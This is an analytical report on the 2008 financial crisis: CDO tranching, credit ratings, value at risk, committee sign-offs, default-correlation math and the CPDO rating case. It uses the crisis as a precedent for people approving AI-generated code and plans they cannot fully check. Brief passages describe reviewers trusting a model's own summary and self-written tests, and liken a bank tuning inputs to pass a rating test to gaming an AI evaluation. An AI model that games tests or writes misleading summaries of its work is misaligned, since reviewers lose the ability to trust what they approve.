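# Approval without understanding in the 2008 financial crisis, as a precedent for AI-generated plans and code

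## What was approved before 2008, who approved it, and why it is compared with AI output

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 began in the American housing market and spread to the banks and insurers that held securities made from home loans. House prices fell, borrowers stopped paying, and the securities lost much of their value. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and the US government rescued the insurer AIG. Many of the worst securities had carried a triple-A credit rating, the highest possible. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) reports that of 30 triple-A slices of such securities that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 had already fallen to "junk".

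People had approved all of this in writing. Bank committees cleared the products, rating agencies voted on the ratings, risk departments set limits, and supervisors examined the banks. Yet the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, concluded that institutions had traded mortgage securities "they never examined, did not care to examine, or knew to be defective". Because this finding includes institutions that knew about the defects, it does not show how much of the damage came from people who did not understand what they were approving.

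The episode is relevant to AI because people now approve plans and computer code written by AI systems, sometimes at a length they could not check line by line. In this report, an artifact is any finished thing submitted for approval, whether it is a security, a risk model or a piece of code. A sign-off is a recorded approval by a named person or committee. An artifact is legible if the person who must approve it can understand it with the time and skill they have.

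### From one mortgage to a synthetic CDO

A bank lends a household money to buy a home, then sells the loan rather than wait thirty years for repayment. The loan goes into a pool with many others, and investors buy claims on the pool's income, called mortgage-backed securities. Bankers divide this income into tranches that take losses in a fixed order, so some investors bear more risk than others. With equal claims, each investor would bear the pool's average risk.

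Consider a pool of 100 mortgages worth one unit each, divided into tranches at the same points as the pools in Coval and colleagues' simulation. The junior tranche bears the first 6 units of loss, the mezzanine tranche the next 6, and the senior tranche, worth 88 units, the rest. If half the money is recovered after each default, as the simulation assumes, five defaults lose 2.5 units, all from the junior tranche. The mezzanine investors lose nothing until the thirteenth default, and the senior investors nothing until the twenty-fifth. In the simulation, the senior tranche received a triple-A rating even though the underlying debts were rated BB+, just below investment grade.

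The middle tranches were hard to sell. Bankers solved this with the collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, which pools other debts (here, the unpopular tranches of many mortgage securities) and cuts the pool into new tranches. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), in *The CDO Machine*, quotes a Credit Suisse banker who told a conference, "So we created the investor." According to *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* (Hardie and MacKenzie, 2014), about 3 percent of a typical subprime mortgage security (one made from loans to borrowers with weak credit) was rated BBB, while 76 percent of a typical CDO built from those BBB tranches was rated triple-A. Most of that 76 percent was a "super-senior" tranche at the top, which the market assumed to be safer than triple-A.

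Suppose a CDO buys 100 units of mezzanine tranches from many pools like the first one and again cuts them at 6 and 12. The table shows the losses, in units, if every pool has the same number of defaults.

| Defaults in each pool of 100 | Mortgage security: junior (6) | Mezzanine (6) | Senior (88) | CDO: junior (6) | Mezzanine (6) | Senior (88) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
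| 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4.7 |
| 18 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 38 |
| 24 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 88 |

The CDO loses nothing at 12 defaults per pool and is entirely worthless at 24, when the senior tranche of the original mortgage security has still lost nothing. But if only one pool in forty went bad, the CDO could lose at most 2.5 units, and its junior investors would absorb the loss. The triple-A rating of a CDO's senior tranche therefore depended on an estimate of default correlation, which is how strongly debts tend to fail together.

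Real chains of securities were longer. Citigroup Mortgage Loan Trust's *Underwriting Agreement* (2006) covers a mortgage security of about $768 million, Series 2006-NC2. Kleros Real Estate Funding III, a CDO underwritten by the Swiss bank UBS, bought part of one A-rated tranche of this security, along with junior tranches of other mortgage securities. At least half of Kleros III's own tranches rated below triple-A then went into other CDOs. By then, a household's monthly payment had been pooled three times.

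A synthetic CDO is built from credit default swaps rather than purchased mortgages. In a credit default swap, one side pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a named debt fails. Suppose one party pays another a monthly fee for protection on the 6-unit mezzanine tranche above. If 18 borrowers default, the tranche loses 3 units and the seller pays the buyer 3 units. Neither needs to own the tranche. A synthetic CDO sells this protection on a list of tranches and divides the fees and losses among its investors. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *FCIC final report*, banks could put one together faster because nobody had to find and buy the assets. Any number of swaps could also refer to the same tranche, so one set of defaulting households could cause losses many times over.

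### What a rating and a value-at-risk figure assert

When an agency rated a security triple-A, it was saying that investors would almost certainly receive what the security promised them. Some ratings described the likelihood of default, while Moody's ratings of CDOs described expected loss, which is the likelihood of default multiplied by the share of the money that investors would then lose. Coval and colleagues use a third agency, Fitch, as their benchmark. Its ten investment grades run from AAA, with an assumed default rate of 0.02 percent a year, or about two in 10,000 securities, down to BBB-, with a rate of only 0.75 percent.

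The agencies stressed that ratings only rank securities from safer to riskier. They did not assess whether the price was fair, or whether the security would tend to fail in a general slump, when its owner could least afford the loss. But they used one scale for everything, and investors who understood triple-A company bonds felt they also understood triple-A CDOs. Roughly 60 percent of structured products worldwide held the top rating, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate issues.

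Banks summed up their own trading risk in another figure, value at risk (VaR), which is the loss that, according to a model, will not be exceeded over a set period with a set probability. If a trading desk lost $12 million on the worst of its last 100 days and $10 million on the second worst, its one-day VaR at 99 percent is $10 million, because it lost no more than that on 99 of the 100 days. If it had lost $400 million on the worst day, its VaR would still be $10 million, because VaR doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. A model fitted to data from calm years will also set VaR too low. A super-senior tranche almost always pays a little and very rarely loses heavily, so VaR is especially likely to miss its risk. Haldane (2009), in *Rethinking the financial network*, called the outputs of such models "seductively precise".

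### The chain of sign-offs

A rating or a VaR figure lets the next person act on a security or portfolio without examining it. Six groups worked this way before 2008. They appear below in roughly the order in which they acted, though the stages often overlapped.

**The product committee.** Before a bank traded a new kind of product, a committee drawn from its departments asked whether the bank could handle it. The minutes of Citigroup's *NY Capital Markets Approval Committee (CMAC)* (2002) show a fairly careful review of a proposal to promise funding for a Canadian company's short-term debt if the market for it stopped functioning. Credit, treasury, legal, tax, market risk and accounting all took part. The committee approved the deal subject to six follow-up items, and after the follow-up it limited the approval to a single transaction.

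A later file, Citigroup's *Product / Control Summary* (2006), is weaker in places. In it, the mortgage trading desk asked for authority to trade credit default swaps on mortgage securities, of which it already held $1.29 billion by face value under an earlier, limited permission. One department after another reported no concerns. Much of the paper deals with whether the back office could confirm and settle about 100 trades a month. The traders had written the pricing model, and the bank's model validation group had approved it in principle. The independent risk department was still reviewing the model, although the same paper lists that department as having no further concerns about supporting the business. On market risk, the desk wrote that the new product did not change the risk factors it already watched, and it did not estimate the losses from a fall in house prices. The committee had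 to judge whether the bank could book, fund, settle and value the product, but it relied largely on the people who wanted to trade the product to explain how it would behave.

**The rating committee.** Each CDO needed a rating, and a group of analysts at the agency voted on it. *Statement of Richard Michalek* (2010) describes the process at Moody's, where Michalek rated such deals as a lawyer from 1999 to 2007. After a bank brought a proposal, a quantitative analyst checked the bank's model and a lawyer checked that the contracts matched the model. A committee gave the bank "comfort" before the bank priced the deal, and a final committee then authorized the rating. The process took four to eight weeks for the simpler kinds of deal, and less time as the deals became standardized.

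The committee certified an expected loss but took the quality of the assets in the pool on trust. Michalek's group used the agency's existing ratings on the underlying securities as inputs and did not re-examine the assets. In many deals it could not have examined them all, because the manager had not finished buying them. A usual guideline was that at least 80 percent of the pool should be in place at closing, but the agency sometimes accepted half or less. The bankers trusted the agency. Michael Lamont, formerly co-head of CDOs at Deutsche Bank, told the Commission that judging the assumptions in the agencies' models "was not what we brought to the table".

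**Risk control.** A department separate from the traders set limits on how much of each type of asset the bank could hold. Barnes (2010) testified that Citigroup's Market Risk group set such limits for the CDO business, including a notional limit on super-senior positions. A notional limit caps face value, so compliance with it shows only that a holding is no larger than the bank intended. Estimates of how much the holding might lose had to come from the rating and the model.

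**Senior executives and the board** approved the strategy and the overall appetite for risk. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the United States must also personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They worked from summaries. *Product Memo for the Discovery Review of Citigroups Complex and Illiquid Products* (2005), by staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes one of them. Three times a year, Citigroup's Risk Committee received a review of positions whose prices the bank could not verify from outside, with an estimate of how far those prices might be off under "stress". The stress figure ranged from 3 to 5 percent, depending on the product. By August 2008, an index of 20 BBB-rated subprime mortgage securities stood at about 5 cents on the dollar. The index covers one of the riskier parts of the market,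 so the two figures are not directly comparable, but an executive who read only the summary would have had no reason to imagine a loss on that scale.

The bank's auditor, an outside accounting firm, gave an opinion on whether the bank's accounts followed the accounting rules and, for listed American companies, whether its controls over financial reporting worked. Auditors test samples and methods. Where no market price existed, the auditor had to judge whether the bank's method of estimating one was reasonable, and much of its evidence came from the bank's own models and price checks.

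**The supervisor.** Government examiners judged whether the bank was sound and its risk management adequate, often by reviewing the bank's own reviews. In a February 2008 letter to Citigroup, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency said that one of its examinations aimed to evaluate the risk information the board received and the bank's "risk governance processes" (OCC, 2008). An examiner who does this well learns a good deal about committees and reports, but would need a separate inquiry to find out whether a particular CDO would survive a fall in house prices.

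### The comparison under test

These people were not necessarily careless. Each had a defined question, most could answer it, and each answer went into the file. But nobody was clearly responsible for working out how the artifact would behave if conditions changed. A file can have every required signature even if none of the signers can answer that question. The comparison with AI output depends on whether the same thing can happen with a plan or a piece of code.

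People often use "rubber-stamping" for different situations that need different remedies. Sometimes there is no record. With Lehman a month from collapse, officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were still trying to find out what risks its derivatives had created. In other cases, a record exists but nobody reads it. Wing Chau, who managed CDOs underwritten mostly by Merrill Lynch, told the Commission that he had relied on the rating agencies. A buyer who relies on ratings has little reason to read the offering documents, however complete they are.

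Sometimes people could read the record but didn't have enough time to understand it. Haldane counted the pages that a diligent investor would have to read: around 200 for a mortgage security, which is a day or two of work, and more than a billion for a CDO made from other CDOs. At one page a minute, a billion pages would take about 1,900 years of nonstop reading. This comparison is somewhat unfair because no analyst would work that way. Hardie and MacKenzie, who drew on 104 interviews with people in these markets, found that investors could get the necessary data through a software system called Intex. But a proper analysis took more skilled labor and computing than the investment could pay for. Deutsche Bank, for example, earned €6 million in a year on €6.3 billion of commitments supporting such investments, a return of 0.10 percent.

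Requiring documentation addresses missing records, and penalties or shorter documents may get reviewers to read the records they have. These measures do little for a reviewer who has read everything and still cannot say what the artifact will do. That reviewer needs more time, more skill, better tools or a simpler artifact, and requiring more documents can make the problem worse.

The signers' failure to understand these products also does not prove that this failure caused the losses. Bankers collected fees on volume, and one of them, impatient with Michalek's careful reading, said "I'll be gone, you'll be gone". A banker who expected to be gone had no reason to understand the securities, and might have sold them even with perfect knowledge of them. However, Hardie and MacKenzie point out that banks lost heavily on triple-A tranches of CDOs that they had built themselves and kept. This suggests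 that the sellers did not know the risks all along, though a bank can also lose money because its traders' bonuses do not depend on what happens later.

The AI counterpart is a person who approves a long plan or a large code change written by a model. In software, the change usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that someone must review before it is merged into the main program. The system automatically logs who approved it, when, and which automated tests it passed. If the change runs to several thousand lines and the reviewer has an hour, the reviewer can read the model's summary, see that the tests pass, and approve. The reviewer then relies on the summary as the buyer of a CDO relied on its rating. If the model also wrote the tests, the reviewer depends on the code's author to assess its risk, much as Citigroup's product committee depended on its traders. One large difference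 is that a reviewer can run code as many times as needed before approving it, whereas no rating committee could try out a national fall in house prices. Plans are harder to try out in advance, so they resemble CDOs more closely.

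## What theory says about how far these products could be understood

A rating committee could at least calculate what a national fall in house prices would do to a CDO. The mathematics is short and was already old by the 2008 crash. *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (Vasicek, 1991), a memo for the credit-risk firm KMV, sets it out and includes a derivation from 1987.

### A number that nobody could observe

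Coval and colleagues begin with two bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of default. The senior tranche loses money only if both bonds default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is 1 percent. If the bonds always default together, it is 10 percent, and the tranche is no safer than either bond. An investor can read everything about each bond and still not know which figure applies.

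For a pool of thousands of loans, Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, uses a single common factor. Vasicek was writing about loans to companies, but the same model works for mortgages. Give each borrower a score for financial health, X, made of two parts:

X = √r · Y + √(1−r) · Z

Y is the same for every borrower and stands for things like house prices and employment. Z differs between borrowers and stands for personal events such as an illness or a lost job. Y and each borrower's Z are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square roots ensure that X also follows this curve and that any two borrowers' scores have a correlation of r. X depends only on Z when r is 0 and only on Y when r is 1, in which case all borrowers have the same score.

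A borrower defaults if X falls below a threshold. Let N(z) be the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z, and let N⁻¹ be the reverse of N, so that N⁻¹(5%) is −1.645. For each borrower to default with probability p, the threshold must be N⁻¹(p). Now suppose that Y is known. The borrower then defaults if Z is below (N⁻¹(p) − √r · Y)/√(1−r), and the chance of that is

p(Y) = N((N⁻¹(p) − √r · Y)/√(1−r))

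Once Y is known, whether each loan defaults depends only on private luck, which averages out in a very large pool. The share of loans that default is therefore p(Y). The table gives this share for p = 5%.

| Common factor Y | Chance of a Y this bad or worse | Share defaulting, r = 0.1 | Share defaulting, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 84% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| −1 | 16% | 8.1% | 9.5% |
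| −2 | 2.3% | 14% | 26% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 23% | 50% |

Defaults exceed some share x whenever Y falls below the value at which p(Y) equals x. Solving for that value and applying N gives the formula:

Chance that defaults exceed x = N((N⁻¹(p) − √(1−r) · N⁻¹(x))/√r)

Suppose a tranche is safe until 20 percent of the pool has defaulted, and nothing is recovered from a defaulted loan. With p = 5% and r = 0.1, the expression in the outer brackets is (−1.645 + 0.949 × 0.842)/0.316, or about −2.68, and the chance of a loss is about 0.4 percent. Raising r to 0.3 raises that chance to about 4.3 percent, and raising p to 10 percent as well raises it to about 15 percent. An analyst who used 5 percent and 0.1 when the true values were 10 percent and 0.3 would understate the risk almost fortyfold. If defaults were independent and each loan had a 5 percent chance of default, the chance of more than 20 defaults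 in a pool of just 100 loans would be about one in 50 million.

Anyone who could use a spreadsheet could do this calculation. The hard part was choosing p and r, because good years are a poor guide to either. When r is 0.3, the median default rate is only 2.5 percent, half the true average, because a few terrible outcomes pull the average up. An analyst would therefore usually see a calm record even if the pool was dangerous. Hull (2010), in *Credit Ratings and the Securitization of Subprime Mortgages*, notes that cumulative default rates on subprime mortgages had been about 5 percent or less between 1999 and 2006, while house prices were mostly rising. The Basel II rules on bank capital used 0.15 for r.

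Vasicek assumes that all the loans in a pool have the same term, default probability and correlation. Real pools are more varied, but the formula also fitted the tail of a simulation of one bank's 479 varied loans reasonably well. The bell curve is a more serious simplification. Hull also tries a distribution in which extreme values of Y are more common, and cites research finding that correlations rise in recessions. Both changes make very large losses more likely, so the simple model, if anything, understates the risk of these securities.

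### Why pooling the middle tranches diversified so little

A CDO's high ratings depended on its mortgage pools not failing together. But in a large pool, individual borrowers' luck has already averaged out. If a hundred large, similar pools depend on the same common factor Y, they have the same default rate, and their mezzanine tranches start losing money at the same moment. Combining them therefore does almost nothing to reduce risk.

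In the earlier example, the tranches are cut at 6 and 12 units, and half the money is recovered after each default. If p is 5 percent and r is 0.3, the formula gives an 11 percent chance that defaults pass 12 percent, the point at which each mezzanine tranche starts to lose money. The CDO's senior tranche starts to lose money when the mezzanine tranches have lost 12 percent of their value. That takes a default rate of only 13.4 percent, which has a 9 percent chance of being reached. The senior tranche is worthless at a default rate of 24 percent, which has a 2.7 percent chance. The second round of pooling therefore lowers the risk of loss only from 11 percent to 9 percent, far above the 0.1 percent that Hull takes as the chance that a triple-A bond defaults within five years.

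Actual BBB tranches were thinner than this one, which made matters worse. Hull describes a mortgage security from 2006 with three BBB tranches, each covering about 1 percent of the pool. They would lose everything once losses on the loans passed 2.4, 3.25 and 4.35 percent. A tranche that thin will usually end up either whole or worthless. If the tranches were infinitely thin and one factor drove all the pools, the CDO would lose either nothing or everything, so all of its tranches would deserve the same rating, BBB.

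The triple-A rating depended on how much of the correlation was common to all the pools. Hull calculates how large a cushion of junior tranches a CDO's senior tranche would need to keep its chance of loss below 0.1 percent. Hull assumes the CDO holds 100 BBB tranches, each absorbing losses between 4 and 5 percent of its pool. The correlation within each pool is 0.2, and lenders recover 75 percent of a defaulted loan.

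| Share of the correlation common to all pools | Cushion needed, 5% of loans expected to default | Cushion needed, 10% expected to default |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 39.7% |
| 25% | 37.9% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 69.1% | 95.4% |
| 75% | 95.2% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The triple-A portion usually made up more than half of a CDO of this kind, so the actual cushion was less than 50 percent. That could be enough only if the pools were largely independent. They might have been if one held only Florida loans and another only California loans. But if each pool contained loans from all over the country, as a well-diversified pool should, nearly all of the correlation among the loans came from factors common to every pool.

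The triple-A ratings on ordinary mortgage securities are much easier to justify, because those tranches had cushions of 15 to 25 percent. With the same correlation and recovery rate, Hull's basic model requires a cushion of 9.6 percent if 5 percent of loans are expected to default and 13.6 percent if 10 percent are. The harshest version, in which extreme values are more common and recoveries shrink as defaults rise, requires more than 40 percent. *The Risk of Tranches Created from Mortgages* (Hull and White, 2010) concludes that the triple-A ratings on mortgage securities were "not totally unreasonable" but that those on CDOs made from their BBB tranches cannot be justified. If that is right, the approvals went wrong mainly at the second round of pooling, and someone who understood the first round well could still have been badly wrong about the second.

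Coval and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from assumptions that favor the CDO. They simulate 40 pools of 100 bonds, where each bond has a 5 percent chance of default over five years. The correlation within each pool is 0.20, and the pools are independent. They combine the mezzanine tranches from the 40 pools into a CDO, then change one assumption at a time and recalculate the ratings, shown here without plus and minus signs.

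| Assumption changed | First-round mezzanine | First-round senior | CDO mezzanine | CDO senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BBB | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Default probability 7.5% | B | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Default probability 10% | CCC | A | Unrated | AAA |
| Default probability 12.5% | CC | BBB | Unrated | B |
| Correlation 0.40 | BB | A | B | AAA |
| Correlation 0.60 | B | BBB | C | AAA |

When the default probability doubles to 10 percent, the first-round mezzanine tranche loses 8 percent of its expected payoff, while the CDO's mezzanine tranche, which had been rated triple-A, loses half. The CDO's senior tranche is still rated triple-A at a default probability of 10 percent but drops to B at 12.5 percent, so its holder would get very little warning.

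At a correlation of r = 0.20, the one-factor formula gives the first-round mezzanine tranche about a 9 percent chance of loss, but Coval and colleagues report 2.07 percent. Their figure matches the formula if 0.20 is the weight on the common factor, √r, which makes r only 0.04. The pattern in the table doesn't depend on which reading is right, but the lower correlation suggests that their starting point was very favorable to the CDO, even before they made the pools independent.

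### What a page count measures

Haldane's count of more than a billion pages for a CDO made of CDOs starts from plausible numbers. The top CDO has a 300-page prospectus and holds tranches of 125 other CDOs. Each of those also has a 300-page prospectus and holds 150 mortgage securities, each with a 200-page prospectus.

Haldane's calculation is wrong, however, because it multiplies the pages of the CDO prospectuses by the pages of the mortgage prospectuses instead of adding them. Each of the 125 CDOs requires 300 + 150 × 200 = 30,300 pages, the figure the same speech gives for a single CDO. The total is 300 + 125 × 30,300, or about 3.8 million pages. At a page a minute, that is seven years of nonstop reading, not 1,900.

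Even 3.8 million is too high, because it assumes that no two CDOs hold the same securities. On that assumption, the product could contain up to 93.75 million mortgages, more than existed in the United States. Hardie and MacKenzie describe 19.6 million mortgages as approaching half of the national total. Much of the reading would therefore repeat the same documents.

Page count is also a poor measure of difficulty. Prospectuses are mostly legal terms, and someone who read all of them would still not have a value for r. A reader with a one-page summary of where the loans were, when they were made and how much borrowers owed relative to the value of their homes would be better placed to ask what would happen if house prices fell by a fifth. Hardie and MacKenzie make a similar point about ordinary mortgage securities, where an investor could learn much of what mattered from a clear picture of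 subprime lending in California or Florida. They doubt that this was feasible for CDOs, which drew on far more loans. But if one factor drove all the pools, a rough summary might have worked even better for a CDO, because the details of individual loans would have averaged out.

A good summary must also be an honest one, and the person best placed to write it was the seller.

### Hiding bad loans in plain sight

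In the economist George Akerlof's example, buyers of used cars can't tell good cars from "lemons", so they offer a middling price. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and the market shrinks or collapses. Tranching was supposed to help with this problem. The economist Peter DeMarzo showed that a seller can reassure buyers by pooling many assets into one CDO, selling the senior tranche and keeping the junior one, because the seller then takes the first losses.

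*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) considers a seller who issues many CDOs instead of one and can choose which loans go into each. In its simplified market, loans come in classes, such as loans in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Loans in a good class default half the time, independently of other classes, while loans in a lemon class always default. The seller knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only roughly how many there might be. Each CDO pays a fixed sum unless defaults in its pool exceed a limit set well above the expected number.

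Suppose each pool holds 100 loans from different classes, the limit is 65 defaults, and one class in twenty is a lemon. If the seller assigns the loans at random, a typical pool gets five lemons and has about a 0.4 percent chance of breaching the limit. But the seller can put 20 lemons into some of the pools, which raises their chance of breaching the limit to about 11 percent. The other pools get slightly fewer lemons, but they were already almost certain to pay, so they gain little and the portfolio as a whole is worth less. Arora and colleagues call the overloaded CDOs a "boobytrap".

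The buyer can see every loan in every pool but can't tell which ones are lemons. The only clue is that certain classes of loan appear together in certain CDOs a little too often. If each class and each CDO is drawn as a dot, with a line wherever a CDO holds a loan from that class, the boobytrap is a group of dots with more lines between them than chance would produce. Computer scientists call this a dense subgraph. A buyer with unlimited computing power could find it by checking every possible group of classes, but with 1,000 classes there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ groups of 100.

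The result depends on the conjecture that no algorithm can detect a dense subgraph planted in a large random graph within a feasible time, meaning one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A simplified version of Arora and colleagues' paper, also called *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, describes this as a more specialized assumption than P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The assumption could therefore be false even if P ≠ NP is true, and a fast algorithm for finding planted subgraphs would let buyers spot the trap.

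If the assumption holds, disclosure alone doesn't protect buyers. Even though every CDO's contents are public in the model, the gap between what the seller and the buyer know can cost more than it would without the CDOs. In some versions of the model, even after the losses arrive, buyers can't prove that the seller tampered with the pools.

Michael Trick objected early on that computers often solve "NP-hard" problems. That label describes the worst cases, and typical ones may be easy. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* (2009) replies that the paper's assumption is not about worst cases. This answers Trick's objection, but it means the result needs a stronger assumption than the usual one. Arora and colleagues point out that sellers could design tamperproof derivatives, at least in their simple setting, and that their theory would be hard to test against historical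 data because there is no public record of firms' derivative trades.

It is also doubtful that buyers lost their money this way. *Asymmetric Information and the Death of ABS CDOs* (Beltran, Cordell and Thomas, 2016) describes how sellers had better information than buyers, both when CDOs were issued and later, about how the collateral was performing. But a seller who wanted to exploit buyers hardly needed a computationally hard puzzle. In the Abacus case, the US securities regulator alleged that Goldman Sachs let an investor who was betting against the deal help to choose its mortgages. Two banks that didn't know this lost almost $1 billion. Traps set for buyers also don't explain the banks' losses on CDOs they had kept. The model treats different classes of loan as independent, so it leaves out the fall in house prices that affected them all. The model is still useful because it shows that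 a complete public record can be impossible for any buyer to interpret, however skilled.

### When checking costs more than the investment earns

Hardie and MacKenzie emphasize a simpler explanation, the cost of analysis, which doesn't depend on a dishonest seller or a conjecture about algorithms. Repackaging the same mortgages adds complexity but can't increase what the borrowers pay. To show the effect, they compare the highest-yielding triple-A tranches of three actual securities, assuming the investor borrows $100 million at the standard interbank rate and earns a margin above it.

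| | Mortgage security | CDO | CDO made of CDOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin per year | 0.24% | 0.40% | 1.30% |
| Income per year | $240,000 | $400,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Mortgages underneath | 4,507 | 352,000 | 19,600,000 |
| Income per mortgage | $53.25 | $1.14 | $0.07 |

Income per mortgage is a crude measure, since nobody needs to study every loan separately. The interviews about the Intex software are better evidence. One interviewee's bank paid $1.5 million a year for it. For an ordinary mortgage security, the software took about 30 seconds to run one scenario, and less on the bank's own machines. Calculating a rough price took about 100,000 scenarios, which was slow but possible if many computers shared the work.

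Running a single scenario on a CDO modeled down to the individual loans took hours. At three hours each, 100,000 scenarios would take 34 years on one machine and about 12.5 days on a thousand machines, even with the work divided perfectly. Managers buying mezzanine tranches to put into CDOs often had a day or less to decide. Hardie and MacKenzie found that CDO analysts typically ran a base case and perhaps three bad scenarios. Sometimes two CDOs bought pieces of each other, so neither could be valued before the other.

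Most people therefore treated each mortgage tranche as if it were a company bond with the same rating, added an assumed correlation, and never looked at the loans. The rating agencies took the same shortcut, using a correlation of about 0.3, while a closer look in a small experiment inside one agency found about 0.8. Investors who relied on the agencies were therefore relying on that shortcut too.

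This reliance could be reasonable if a full analysis cost more than the investment would earn. Suppose an investor holds $100 million of the CDO tranche in the table for five years and earns $2 million. If the tranche is as safe as a triple-A bond, the expected loss is about $60,000, on the Moody's figures that Hull uses. If it is as risky as the CDO's senior tranche in the one-factor example, the expected loss is over $5 million, and the investor should not buy it. If a full analysis costs $3 million, an investor who pays for it ends up $1 million behind even if it shows that the tranche is safe. The sensible choices are then to trust the rating or to stay away, and which is better depends on how likely the rating is to be badly wrong.

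Investors didn't check these products because checking was expensive, but that doesn't show they were right to buy them. One of Hardie and MacKenzie's interviewees didn't understand CDOs made of other CDOs either, and refused to deal in them for that reason, calling them "computationally intractable".

Most buyers also didn't need a full analysis. Pricing a CDO accurately might take 100,000 scenarios, but checking whether it would survive a large national fall in house prices took only one. A computer could run that scenario overnight, so computing time is a weak excuse for leaving it out. The analysts who did run a few bad scenarios had to decide how bad to make them, and they couldn't have settled that with more computing power.

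Relying on other people's analysis had worked before. In the older market for mortgage securities, specialist investors bought the mezzanine tranches, examined the electronic loan records and earned enough to pay for the effort. Buyers of the senior tranches could depend on them because the specialists would lose money first. CDOs then began to buy the same mezzanine tranches at lower returns and with less time for analysis. They displaced the specialists, but senior investors kept relying on analysis that hardly anyone was still doing.

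Theory can't establish what any of these people knew. An analyst who sets r at 0.1 because data from good years suggest that value gets the same answer as one who does so because a client wants a triple-A rating. A buyer who weighed the cost of checking and decided to trust the agency signs the same approval as one who never considered it. Distinguishing these cases takes testimony, internal messages and evidence of what people did with their own money.

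## What a court and a regulator found about the triple-A rating of one product

The constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) is a rare case in which outsiders can read what the members of a rating committee wrote to each other before a vote. The Dutch bank ABN Amro invented the product in 2006, and the agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated it triple-A. Thirteen local councils in New South Wales, Australia, bought CPDO notes, lost more than 90 percent of their money within two years, and sued. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012), Justice Jayne Jagot of the Federal Court of Australia reconstructed the rating input by input and concluded that no reasonably competent agency could have given it.

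A CPDO held no mortgages, but it went through the same kind of committee, on the same rating scale, as a mortgage CDO.

### How the product made and lost money

The CPDO used investors' cash as collateral for selling credit default swaps, which protect the buyer against default. The swaps covered two indices of investment-grade companies, one American and one European. The yearly fee for this protection, as a share of the amount protected, is called the spread. In mid-2006 the spreads on the two indices averaged about 36 basis points (0.36%). The first CPDO promised 2 percentage points a year more than the interbank rate, when other triple-A company debt paid roughly the interbank rate, according to *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* (Gordy and Willemann, 2010). To earn that much from such small fees, it sold protection on up to 15 times the money invested.

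Suppose investors put in $100 and the CPDO sells protection on $1,500. At 36 basis points, it collects $5.40 a year. A contract with five years to run changes in value by roughly 4.5 times any change in the spread, so a rise of 10 basis points costs the CPDO about $6.75 on its existing contracts. Its next contracts will pay $1.50 a year more. If the spread soon falls back, the CPDO recovers the loss and keeps the extra fees. If the spread rises by 130 basis points and stays there, the loss is about $88. The CPDO was therefore a bet that, after any rise, spreads would return to their average before the money ran out.

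A formula set the size of the bet. In the typical version that Gordy and Willemann give, the target leverage is

multiplier × (value of all promised payments − net asset value) / (spread × years remaining)

A loss widens the gap on the top line and calls for a larger stake, although a higher spread partly offsets this. ABN Amro itself compared the design to the "casino strategy" of doubling the bet after a loss. That strategy works only for a gambler with unlimited money, and the CPDO's leverage was capped at 15 times. The Rembrandt notes that the councils bought started at the cap and stayed there, so the stake could not grow after a loss and recovery depended on spreads falling.

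The bet could end early in two ways. If the CPDO built up enough money to cover every remaining payment, it "cashed in" and stopped taking risk. If its net asset value fell below 10 percent of the original investment, it "cashed out" and investors received what was left after fees.

### How the rating passed the test

S&P tested a CPDO by simulating about 100,000 possible ten-year histories of the market. The CPDO could be rated triple-A only if it failed to pay in less than 0.728 percent of them. ABN Amro had hired S&P to rate other products and employed two former S&P staff, so it knew roughly how the test would work. The bank ran the simulations itself and looked for inputs that would make the CPDO pass, much as a developer might tune an AI system's output to a known test. At least one person at S&P thought the bank had in effect "gamed" the model, whether it meant to or not.

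The table sets the bank's proposed inputs, and those S&P finally used, beside the evidence available in 2006. Spreads are in basis points.

| Input | Evidence in 2006 | ABN Amro's proposal | S&P's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting spread | About 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Long-term average spread | Just over 50 since the indices began; S&P's own earlier estimate was 72 | 100 | 40 for one year, then 80 for nine |
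| Volatility | About 28% since the indices began; S&P used 35% for a similar product | 25% | 15% |
| Speed of return to the average | 40% was a middling assumption | 40% | 40% |

The CPDO did better in the simulations when the assumed long-term average spread was higher, even though high spreads mean that the market expects more companies to default. An average of 100 could therefore look like a pessimistic assumption when it was a generous one. The CPDO may have done better because the model generated defaults separately from spreads, which let a simulated CPDO collect the high fees of a bad market without the defaults that would normally accompany them.

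Volatility measures how widely spreads swing. In the version of S&P's model that Gordy and Willemann describe, the logarithm of the spread S changes over a short time dt by

κ(θ − log S)dt + σ dW

Here θ is the level to which log S tends to return, κ is the speed of return, σ is the volatility and dW is a random shock drawn from a bell curve. If a spread starts at its usual level of 40 basis points, with κ at 0.4 and σ at 28 percent, it has about a 2 percent chance of being above 64 basis points a year later. If σ is 15 percent instead, the chance is less than one in 10,000.

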